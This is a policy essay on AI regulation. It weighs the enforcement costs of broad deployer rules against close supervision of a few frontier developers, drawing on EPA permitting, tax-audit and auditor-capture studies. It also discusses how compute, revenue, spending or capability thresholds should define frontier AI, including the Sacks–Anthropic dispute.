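The draft also presumes that AI materially influenced a decision if the person who made it saw the software's output about an applicant and the decision agreed with that output. A business can rebut this by showing, for example, that the person independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption penalizes accurate software, because an experienced loan officer will often reach the same conclusion for her own reasons. Some businesses might stop giving their staff such software to avoid the duties.

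The Chamber represents the businesses that would pay these costs, so it has an interest in emphasizing them. Its comments identify likely sources of expense but don't show how large the total would be.

### Do rules on use slow adoption?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on use could slow diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. They draw on the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology often come from its spread rather than its invention. Diffusion usually works best when many people are free to experiment.

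Texas's failed HB 1709 would have required businesses to write assessments that raised technical questions even AI researchers might struggle to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that some businesses would have avoided AI altogether, while others would have left decisions about it to senior managers. They also warn that legislators who regulate uses of AI today will write into law current ideas about how to run a business and may accidentally prohibit better ones.

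Suppose a company's staff want to try 20 small uses of AI, each worth about $2,000. If each use requires a $3,000 assessment, the company will try none and lose $40,000 of benefits. With a $200 notice instead, it will try all 20 and gain $36,000 after paying for the notices. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore much stronger against heavy duties like those in HB 1709 than against light ones. It is also weaker against a law like Colorado's, which leaves out most everyday uses.

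Ball and Ramakrishnan give no measurements of adoption, but Johnson and his co-authors cite several earlier studies in which privacy rules slowed the adoption of new technology. Supporters of regulating models see slower adoption as a reason to put duties on developers, so that everyone else can use AI as they like.

### Can trust speed adoption?

Defenders of regulation reply that people adopt a technology faster when they trust it. Suppose a sound hiring tool is worth $10,000 to an employer, and a biased one costs the employer $30,000 in bad hires and lawsuits. If one in four tools is biased and employers can't tell which, the expected gain from buying one is zero. If a law reduces the biased share to one in ten, the expected gain rises to $6,000, and the law encourages adoption as long as complying costs the employer less than that.

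Regulation can build buyers' trust in AI tools only if it removes bad tools or helps buyers recognize them. Telling job applicants that an employer uses AI does little to show the employer whether the tool is any good, though complaints from applicants might eventually reveal a problem. Testing by the developer or an independent auditor would help more. The need for trust therefore supports duties on developers at least as strongly as duties on those who use their tools.

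The GDPR provides little evidence either way. The Oxford researchers note that app downloads grew by about 16 percent between late 2017 and late 2018, so the law did not stop people from using apps. But figures from Janßen and her co-authors imply that the number of Android users was growing by about 12 percent a year, which could explain most of the increase.

Janßen and her co-authors also mention studies in which companies had fewer customers after the GDPR but earned more from each. Greater trust could explain this, or the people who agreed to share their data may already have been the most valuable customers.

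Trust probably matters most where mistakes are serious and hard for a buyer to detect, as in medicine, lending and hiring. Rules limited to such decisions could speed adoption there. Applying them to every use of AI would mostly add costs for people who already trust it with simple tasks, such as writing a birthday card.

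## How many firms can a regulator supervise well?

Firms are more likely to obey a law if they expect someone to check. Suppose an agency has enough staff for 1,000 inspection days a year. It could spend 200 days a year at each of 5 frontier developers, or visit each of 10,000 deployers for one day every ten years. In 200 days, inspectors could read a developer's test logs, interview its safety staff and repeat some of its experiments. A deployer would probably replace its AI software several times between visits.

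### Why rare inspections need large fines

A firm that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more than it expects to pay in fines. If a violation saves the firm G and the regulator catches it with probability p, the fine must be at least G/p to deter the firm.

A deployer might save $5,000 a year by not explaining its decisions. If the regulator always caught it, a fine of just over $5,000 would be enough to deter it. If the deployer has a one in ten chance of being inspected each year, the fine has to be more than $50,000. If a one-day inspection uncovers only half of all violations, the chance of being caught drops to one in twenty and the fine has to be more than $100,000.

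Many small firms couldn't pay $100,000, and raising a fine beyond everything a firm owns adds no deterrence. Fining firms for each person affected works better against large deployers. Under California's privacy regulations, an ordinary violation can cost up to about $2,500, so an employer that failed to notify 1,000 applicants might owe as much as $2.5 million. If it had a one in twenty chance of getting caught, its expected fine would be at most $125,000. At the same odds, an employer with 10 applicants would have an expected fine of at most $1,250, which may be less than the cost of complying.

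Even constant supervision doesn't deter violations if the maximum fine is too low. Suppose a developer saves $20 million by skipping tests it promised to run. An inspector catches the developer, and the state fines it $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation. The developer is still $19 million better off, unless the state counts several violations or the developer loses customers because of bad publicity.

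### The permit program that almost grew 400-fold

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once nearly had to turn a narrow, heavy program into a broad, heavy one. The Clean Air Act requires two kinds of permit for large factories and power stations. Anyone who builds or significantly alters a plant that could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year (100 for some types) needs a construction permit and must use the best available pollution controls. Any plant that could emit 100 tons a year also needs an operating permit.

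These thresholds suited ordinary pollutants, because only a fairly large plant emits 100 tons of them. But burning fuel releases far more carbon dioxide than other pollutants, so the heating system of a shop or an apartment building could exceed the same thresholds. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that the Act's definition of "air pollutant" includes greenhouse gases. The EPA then set greenhouse gas standards for new cars and concluded that, once those standards took effect in January 2011, large emitters of greenhouse gases would automatically need permits too.

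EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010) estimates the effect of applying the Act's thresholds to greenhouse gases. The number of plants and buildings that needed operating permits would have risen from about 15,000 to 6.1 million, and the number of construction permits from about 800 a year to about 82,000. State and local authorities, which issue most of the permits, would have spent $22.5 billion a year on the two programs instead of $74 million. Operating permits alone would have taken 460 million hours a year, the work of about 230,000 full-time employees.

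The authorities could not have hired that many people. In a survey of 43 state and local agencies, a quarter had a hiring freeze. Assuming a 40-fold increase in permits, the agencies expected the average wait for an operating permit to grow from six months to ten years without more staff. The EPA expected an increase more than ten times as large.

The EPA had also underestimated how much work it takes to supervise small businesses. It first assumed that an official would spend 60 hours on a construction permit for a shop or apartment building, 20 percent of the time needed for a factory. After reading public comments, it raised the estimate to 210 hours, or 70 percent. Public notices, hearings and replies to comments take time whatever the applicant's size, and inexperienced applicants need more help. An AI regulator might find that a dental practice takes almost as long to review as a bank.

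### The EPA's higher thresholds

To avoid this, the EPA set much higher thresholds and introduced them in two steps. From January 2011, only plants that already needed permits for other pollutants had to address greenhouse gases. From July 2011, plants that could emit 100,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year would need permits for that reason alone, as would existing plants of that size that made changes adding 75,000 tons or more. The EPA promised not to require permits for plants below 50,000 tons until at least April 2016.

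The agency's estimates show how little the smallest sources would have added.

| Who must address greenhouse gases | Plants in the programs | Share of emissions covered | Yearly cost to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only plants that need permits anyway | 15,000 | 65% | $78 million |
| Also plants above 100,000 tons (the EPA's choice) | 15,550 | 67% | $105 million |
| Also plants above 50,000 tons | 18,500 | 70% | $147 million |
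| Also plants above 25,000 tons | 22,500 | 75% | $355 million |
| Everyone above the thresholds in the Act | 6.1 million | 78% | $22.5 billion |

Lowering the threshold from 100,000 tons to 25,000 would have covered another 8 percent of emissions for $250 million a year, or about $31 million for each percentage point. Lowering it further to the thresholds in the Act would have added only 3 points, at more than $7 billion each. These figures count the emissions of the plants covered, not the reductions the permits would have achieved, and they leave out what the plants would have spent.

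By this measure, the EPA's threshold looks too high, because lowering it to 25,000 tons would have added a good deal of coverage for fairly little extra burden. But the authorities would have needed about 2,900 full-time employees instead of about 750, and the EPA thought they couldn't expand that quickly.

An AI regulator would want a similar table before choosing a threshold. For hiring software, the table could show what share of job applications the largest 100, 1,000 and 10,000 employers receive. If a few large employers receive most applications, inspecting those employers would protect most applicants. A table for catastrophic risk would be harder to make because nobody can count disasters that haven't happened.

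### The Supreme Court's decision

In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), the US Supreme Court rejected the EPA's solution. The Court agreed that requiring permits at the Act's thresholds would make no sense, because Congress had designed both programs for "a relative handful of large sources". But it held that an agency cannot replace clear numbers in a law with its own. The EPA therefore could not require a permit solely because of a plant's greenhouse gas emissions.

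The vote on that question was 5–4, according to Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court Renders Split Decision in Major Climate Change Case* (2014). Seven justices agreed that the EPA could still require greenhouse gas controls at plants that needed permits anyway. The EPA therefore kept nearly all of its coverage, since it estimated that those plants produced 65 percent of the emissions, compared with 67 percent under the rule the Court struck down.

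A fixed compute threshold in an AI law may end up covering more developers than the regulator can supervise. If computing becomes so cheap that thousands of developers cross the threshold, an American agency can't raise it unless the law allows that. The agency might have to enforce the law against only the largest developers, which would leave the others unsure whether they had to comply.

### Choosing whom to inspect

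An agency doesn't have to divide its inspections evenly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested how much it matters which plants an inspector visits. The regulator doubled the rate of inspections at one group of industrial plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly.

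The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's usual inspections, because officials already had some idea which plants were dirty. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

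This makes supervising 10,000 deployers look less hopeless. Instead of visiting each one once a decade, the agency could spend 10 days a year at each of the 100 that worried it most, but it would need some way to identify them. Unfair software is harder to detect than pollution, which an inspector can measure at the chimney. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision and usually can't tell whether the software treats other people differently. Complaints would help the agency most where the law requires employers to tell applicants about their use of AI.

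### Raising penalties for repeat offenders

Agencies can also save effort by treating a firm more strictly after it breaks the rules. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA and state agencies can designate a plant as a "high priority violator". The plant then faces more inspections and larger fines until it fixes its problems.

For example, in 2011, after a series of minor violations, someone at a Texas oil refinery closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up in a pipeline, which leaked benzene and other chemicals, and the refinery became a high priority violator. When it had another minor release in 2012, officials doubled the fine because of that status. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring, and returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

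*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the value of this system using records from nearly every plant in the most polluting American industries between 2007 and 2013. It models how plants decide when to invest in pollution control, then simulates what would happen if fines stopped rising for repeat offenders. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. Keeping damage at the same level would require raising total fines by 519 percent.

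Escalation works because a firm can avoid the largest fines by fixing the problem, so regulators seldom have to impose them. It also helps when officials don't know how much compliance costs each firm, since firms that can comply cheaply will tend to do so before their fines rise. Blundell and colleagues estimated that high priority status alone cost a plant as much as a $10,900 fine every three months, perhaps because it damaged the plant's reputation. Making fines escalate more steeply would have had little effect.

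The data contain more than 2.3 million quarterly records, which implies roughly 80,000 plants. American agencies therefore already supervise far more firms than they could watch closely. They can do this partly because most plants need little attention at any one time, and officials can use a plant's record to decide where to look next.

Escalation is less suitable for catastrophic risks, because a first violation may kill people. It would fit a developer that publishes its reports late, but not one that lets a model help design a virus.

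### Colorado's plan to focus on the worst violations

Colorado's attorney general must enforce the state's law on automated decisions against organizations of every size, and has said that the first targets will be "egregious and intentional violations". This is a reasonable priority for an agency with limited staff, but intent is hard to judge from outside. A lender that hides its use of AI and one that has never heard of the law would both fail to send the required notice. The statement might also reassure careless firms, which could do as much harm as dishonest ones.

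Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objects that the statement doesn't bind the department and gives no examples of an egregious violation. The Chamber wants the first duties to start at least a year after the final rules are published, or a grace period, or staged deadlines. Failing that, it wants the policy written into the rules and a chance for businesses to correct a violation before they face penalties.

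Giving businesses a chance to correct violations could work much like the EPA's system if the state recorded each violation and penalized the next one more heavily. Without such a record, a business could ignore the law until someone complained, then correct that one violation without penalty.

### Special offices for large taxpayers

Tax agencies often assign extra staff to the largest firms. In Indonesia, the government moved about 330 of the largest taxpayers in each region, roughly 4 percent of the total, to special offices with many more staff per taxpayer. In *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates*, Basri, Felix and colleagues (2021) compared these firms with similar ones that did not move and found that the move increased a firm's tax payments by 128 percent on average over six years. The effect grew over time.

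They also used changes in Indonesia's corporate tax rates to estimate how much firms' taxable income responds to the rate. Combining the two results, they calculated that better tax administration for a few firms raised as much revenue as an 8-percentage-point increase in the top rate would have raised from all firms. Legislators may likewise gain more from hiring inspectors to enforce existing AI rules than from adding new ones.

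A drawback is that a threshold for closer supervision can distort firms' behavior, much as a threshold for heavier duties does. In Spain, a special unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms bunched just below that figure to avoid the unit's attention.

Spanish firms bunched more in industries where transactions leave a longer paper trail. If a firm sells to other businesses, an inspector can compare its invoices with its customers' records, so the firm has more to fear from stricter monitoring. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez concluded that inspectors and records each make the other more useful. An AI law would similarly need both inspectors and a duty to keep logs, since each would achieve little without the other. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez also estimated that Spain would gain substantially from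 extending stricter monitoring to smaller firms, so an agency can concentrate too much on the largest.

American tax audits fit the same pattern. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth by income raises more than $12, while a dollar spent on the bottom half raises about $5. Much of the money comes in later years, because people report more income after an audit. These returns favor auditing high earners first, though $5 for each dollar is still a good return.

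None of these tax studies measures harm. A large firm usually owes more tax than a small one, so an auditor has more to recover from it, but the AI developer with the most revenue is not necessarily the most dangerous.

### Getting information from third parties

Tax agencies supervise millions of people cheaply by getting information from third parties, such as employers. An employer with 1,000 workers reports each worker's pay to the government and usually withholds the tax. A computer can then compare those figures with the workers' tax returns without anyone visiting them. A worker who wanted to hide wages would need the employer's help, but the employer has a reason to report them because wages reduce its taxable profit.

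Evasion is common where no third party reports income. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) cite research suggesting that people in Italy and Denmark may fail to declare more than 40 percent of such income. Small firms account for 43 percent of unpaid tax in the United Kingdom, yet tax agencies tend to spend more of their audit resources on large firms.

The closest equivalent in AI may be reports from cloud providers about large training runs. Cloud companies already measure how much computing power each customer rents, because they bill for it. They could report any customer that rented enough to train a frontier model, and the regulator could compare their reports with the developers' own. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to identify these customers. This method would miss developers that own their data centers, but few do, and the data centers are hard to hide.

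Software suppliers could do something similar for deployers. A company that sells hiring software to 2,000 employers could give the regulator a list of them, and the regulator could check which ones notify their applicants. That would take much less work than searching for 2,000 employers one at a time. But the supplier has little reason to report its customers accurately, whereas an employer has a reason to report wages because it wants to deduct them from its profit. An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may have no supplier to report it.

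Third-party reports also work better for tax than for AI because the reported number largely determines what a person owes. A list of employers that use AI doesn't show which ones discriminate, and a record of computing power doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. An AI regulator could use these reports to decide where to look, but someone would still have to investigate.

A regulator can check some light duties without any reports. Software could check whether employers' job pages mention AI, much as Johnson and his co-authors checked thousands of websites in their GDPR research. But the software couldn't tell whether an employer's explanation for a rejection was true, so someone would have to check the employer's records. Broad regulation is therefore much easier to enforce when inspectors can see from outside whether a firm complies.

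### What AI regulators can do now

In the EU, the European AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities will mostly supervise high-risk uses. The AI Office has far fewer firms to supervise. Epoch AI's count in May 2026 implies about 18 models above the EU's compute threshold. If ten people spent three months on each, reviewing all of them would take 45 people working for a year. National authorities will have to supervise employers, lenders, schools and hospitals, and in late 2025 some governments had not yet chosen their authorities.

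The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making these tests mandatory and strengthening the center. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines the proposal. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on how well CAISI could keep up with new models. Anthropic proposed a stricter system the same month, which would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed.

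More staff wouldn't solve every problem, because some of the tests don't exist yet. Khan notes that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The government has classified intelligence and weapons experts who could help, but it lacks the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use them. Vague definitions could also cause delay. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

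State offices differ in whom they supervise and how much help they have. New York gave its frontier law to the Department of Financial Services, which has experience closely supervising large companies. Illinois's attorney general will be able to rely on yearly reports from private auditors. Colorado's attorney general has the broadest task and no auditors to help. If reviewing one small deployer took the 210 hours that the EPA allowed for a shop's construction permit, reviewing 10,000 once would take more than 1,000 people a year. If staff only checked for a notice and spent an hour on each deployer, five people could finish in a year.

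### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026 two frontier developers began to let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared the METR staff to the examiners that bank regulators station at large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

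OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Six people who each work 200 days a year can give a single company 1,200 days of scrutiny, more than the whole agency in the example at the start had for all the firms it supervised. The same level of scrutiny would take 30 people for five developers and 60,000 for 10,000 deployers.

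METR's early work suggests close access can produce independent criticism. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

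Bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, whereas these evaluators have only the access the companies agreed to. METR can warn the public about a dangerous practice but can't order Anthropic to stop it. A government could strengthen these evaluators by making access compulsory and requiring companies to send unredacted reports to a regulator. Khan recommends this kind of confidential filing for developers' own safety reports, so that officials can check whether a company has left out something important.

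Even compulsory access has technical limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of confidence that an audit can provide. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends that the most advanced developers soon move to the second level, which gives auditors more access to private information and covers more of the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

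An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated checks and new reviews after major releases or incidents, as well as periodic audits. Many of them work for organizations that assess AI models and might gain business from such a requirement, but the problem is real. Illinois's yearly audits could easily miss a model that a developer trained, used internally and replaced between visits.

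### The danger of capture

Capture happens when a regulator starts serving the companies it supervises instead of the public. Supervising a few firms closely makes this more likely, because the same people work together for years, the companies control most of the information, and inspectors may hope to work for them later. Capture also does more damage when there are few firms. If an inspector becomes too friendly with the ten small deployers she visits, thousands of others are unaffected, but if the team supervising one of five frontier developers becomes too friendly with it, a fifth of the industry has no effective supervision.

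The same risk applies to private auditors. In *Truthtelling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied environmental audits in Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers changed the market to give auditors a reason to report accurately. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

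OpenAI's proposal would have each large developer hire its own auditor once a year, much as the Gujarat plants did. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an auditor that lost one client might lose much of its income. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They would also require a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer, and they want researchers to find ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The United States created a similar board for the auditors of public companies.

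Under broad regulation, businesses can still capture the regulator by influencing the people who write the rules. Few small deployers will send a lawyer to a hearing, but a group like the Chamber can speak for thousands of them. Broad regulation mainly avoids a close relationship between one inspector and one company.

Khan sees a further risk in OpenAI's plan for CAISI to develop its tests together with the companies it would evaluate. Whoever knows most about the technology will strongly influence the tests, and an agency that keeps updating its standards gives companies repeated chances to weaken them. Public consultation and written reasons for each change would make the standards harder to weaken.

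Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess, the government could do the work itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. It would first need access to the models, up-to-date methods and expert staff, most of which the laboratories have now. The government could get these quickly from the laboratories, but it would then depend on them. Building its own capacity would take longer, and companies would keep releasing new models in the meantime.

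## Where should the line around frontier AI be drawn?

A regulator can supervise frontier developers closely only while there are few of them, so it matters a great deal how a law defines them. If the threshold is too low, companies with fairly harmless models pay for audits and reports, and inspectors have less time for everyone else. A dangerous model can go unregulated if the threshold is too high or based on the wrong measure. The state laws in the US set the threshold at 10^26 training operations and the EU sets it at 10^25, but Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, argues that such definitions have no strong technical basis.

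### How a fixed line widens

President Joe Biden's administration first used the 10^26 figure in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, became the first to reach it in February 2025. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will be above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Falling prices are one reason a fixed compute threshold would cover more companies over time. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. If the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year, the same run costs about $34 million four years later, and many more companies can afford it.

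A more recent count by Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 as of May 2026, far fewer than the projected 30. The list is probably incomplete, but the gap is a reason to treat the figure of 200 with caution.

The number of models also matters less than the number of companies. If ten companies trained 200 large models between them, the regulator would still have only ten companies to watch, but if 100 companies trained them, a narrow law would become fairly broad. California's SB 53 limits this effect by applying its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

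New York's RAISE Act originally had a different safeguard, a minimum training cost of $100 million. At the prices above, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations today but would buy 3 × 10^26 in four years, so the cost condition would have gradually raised the line. The March 2026 amendments replaced it with California's wording.

Maldonado considers the widening a mistake because it imposes costs on developers whose models are far from posing a catastrophic risk, and because it blurs the difference between frontier models and the many other capable ones. This is a good objection if the law is meant to monitor the newest and least understood models.

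This objection is weaker if the purpose is to prevent a particular harm. A model that could help someone design a virus in 2027 could still do so in 2030, when it is far behind the frontier. A new model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will probably also be more capable than Grok 3 was, because training methods will have improved. Raising the line makes most sense for dangers that defenders have had time to prepare for.

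### Capable models below the line

Better methods also cause the opposite error, because they let a developer reach a dangerous ability with less computation and stay below the line. Maldonado mentions two shortcuts besides distillation: pruning, which removes parts of a model, and quantization, which stores its weights less precisely. Both can produce a smaller model that behaves much like the original.

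Because SB 53 also counts the compute used for later modifications, a developer probably couldn't avoid the law by pruning its own large model. Distillation is a bigger gap, because it can create a new model that took little compute to train. The first version of New York's law covered distilled models, but the 2026 amendments removed that provision as well.

Training computation also doesn't include the computation a model uses when someone runs it. Suppose two developers each train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. One model answers immediately, while the other works on each problem for an hour, trying several approaches and checking the results. The second model might be far better at finding a flaw in a bank's software, but a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations exempts both.

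Counting computation at the time of use wouldn't solve this, because the total depends on how popular a model is. If a short answer takes 2 × 10^14 operations, a billion people who each ask 1,000 questions will use 2 × 10^26 in total, even if the model is weak. A law could instead count the most computation a model can use on one task, but customers can often increase that figure themselves by running the model again.

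### Five possible triggers

Legislators could define a frontier developer by training computation, revenue, research spending, what its models can do in tests, or how close they are to the best available.

| Trigger | How well it tracks danger | Ease of measurement | Need for updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Roughly, but it misses efficient models | Fairly easy, and possible before training | Frequent, as prices fall and methods improve |
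| Company revenue | Poorly, though it shows who can afford to comply | Easy for total revenue, harder for revenue from AI | Low, apart from inflation |
| Research spending | Fairly well for leading developers, but it misses cheap copies | Fairly easy once the law defines research | Occasional, as budgets grow |
| Tested capability | Best, if the tests are good | Hard, and mostly possible only after training | Constant, because the tests go out of date |
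| Distance from the best model | Well for new dangers, poorly for older ones that remain | Hard, because the best models may be secret | Low for the line itself, high for the tests |

A revenue threshold appeals to people who want to protect small companies. Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, argue that computation and training cost do not separate small developers from large ones and that revenue may do so better. The firm has an obvious interest in exempting companies it owns shares in, but its point about what small companies can afford is sound. A revenue threshold could still miss a dangerous model built by a laboratory with few customers.

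A law that counts only revenue from AI also raises an accounting problem. If a search engine shows an AI answer above its advertisements, someone has to decide how much of the advertising revenue came from AI. Counting total revenue would avoid this question, but the law would then cover a supermarket chain that trained one large model.

### The $1 billion entity-based trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative trigger would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. It would apply to the company all year, whatever model it was working on. A developer that spent $1.2 billion on ten models of 8 × 10^25 operations each would be covered, although none of its models would reach 10^26 operations.

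Cheaper computing pushes small companies over a computation threshold, but it doesn't push them over a spending threshold in the same way. If a training run that costs $140 million today costs $34 million in four years, a company that repeats it then will be further below the $1 billion threshold than a company that does it now. Legislators would still have to review the figure, because inflation and growing budgets would gradually bring more companies over it.

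The law would also have to define spending carefully. The FRONTIER Act's test counts spending on AI development regardless of how a company accounts for it, so a company couldn't get below the line by spreading the cost of a data center over ten years. The trigger's main weakness, which Ball and Ramakrishnan concede, is that it would miss a dangerous model from a company well behind the frontier. It might also cover a company that spends a great deal on poor models.

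### Why developers might not look for danger

A line based on tested capability comes closest to what legislators care about, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it could discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities. Suppose a thorough test costs $1 million and has a 30 percent chance of finding an ability that triggers new legal duties, which would cost $20 million to meet. The expected cost of testing is then $7 million, while a developer that doesn't test pays nothing and can truthfully report that it knows of no danger.

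A law can reduce this problem by making the tests compulsory for every company above another threshold, such as a level of spending. An outside tester would also help, because a developer testing its own model might choose easy questions. A capability trigger would also come too late for duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft, because a developer can't fully test a model until it has trained it.

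### How close to the frontier is close enough?

A line set relative to the best models moves automatically as they improve, and the number of models it covers depends on the margin. By Raschka's measurements of open-weight models in December 2026, a rule for models within six months of the frontier would have covered both Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, while a four-month margin would have covered only Kimi.

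Under a relative line, a developer's duties would also depend on its competitors. A model within the margin in March could fall outside it by June because another company had released a better one. Developers would find it hard to plan, and duties would lapse for models that were just as dangerous as before. A relative line therefore suits duties meant to discover unknown dangers, such as wide-ranging tests of new models, better than lasting duties such as protecting model weights.

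What triggers a rule should depend on the rule's purpose. A group of frontier AI experts, convened by Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, made this point in a 2025 draft report. LawAI agreed in its comments that models and their risks vary so much that different policies need different criteria for whom to include. It added that legislators might worry more about holding back innovation among many start-ups bringing AI into health care than among a few large companies with steady funding developing frontier models.

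### Correcting the line

The EU starts with a computation threshold but lets both regulators and developers argue about capability. The AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses a systemic risk, unless the developer shows that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is sensible because the developer has the test results.

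The right to rebut lets developers seek an exemption for harmless models above the line, and the European AI Office can designate dangerous smaller models below it. Both mechanisms depend on officials who can judge the evidence. A developer might submit only the tests on which its model did badly, and officials can't designate a model they don't know about.

The European Commission can also change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a rule the law empowers it to make. The AI Act mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. SB 53, by contrast, requires only a yearly reassessment, according to Maldonado. The difference matters in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in the EPA case that an agency can't replace a clear number in a law with its own.

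Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI, the federal center that tests frontier models, to develop a definition of frontier AI based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would tie the rule more closely to the dangers it is meant to address, but companies would find it harder to predict whether the law will apply to them. A developer deciding in January whether to spend $100 million on a training run might not know what its duties will be when the run ends in July.

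Officials could also misuse the power to decide which companies to regulate. According to Quartz, the Trump administration added Anthropic to a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If officials had to publish their reasons and companies could quickly appeal to a court, it would be harder to designate a company as punishment for a political dispute.

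### Sacks and Anthropic

The most public dispute about the line is over Anthropic's proposals to Congress. David Sacks, a technology investor who advised President Trump on AI, has long accused the company of wanting rules that hurt its competitors. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said were damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

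Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) recommended covering only developers that meet two conditions. The first is developing models that take more than 10^25 operations to train. The second is either earning more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The framework accepted that the line would need to change. It recommended that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academics and civil society. It also noted that dangerous models might take less computation to train in future, in which case a threshold based on capability might make sense.

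Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the charge of self-interest in August. He wrote that the company had tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Fortune (2026). He pointed out that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a revenue or spending threshold.

The argument resumed in October, when Politico published Anthropic's draft bill. The next day Sacks asked on X whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He accepted that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

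David Sacks repeated the objection on November 30, after Amodei again called for federal legislation. The leading models take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks argued that the threshold would therefore impose compliance costs on smaller developers that the richest labs could absorb more easily.

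He has a point about the computation figure. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise, while a run of 10^27 costs about $1.4 billion. But neither account of his remarks mentions the condition on revenue or spending, which would exempt most start-ups however much computation they used.

### Did the October draft keep the second condition?

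Sacks's objection therefore depends on whether the leaked draft still required a company to have large revenue or research spending. Public statements about the draft suggest that it did but don't prove it.

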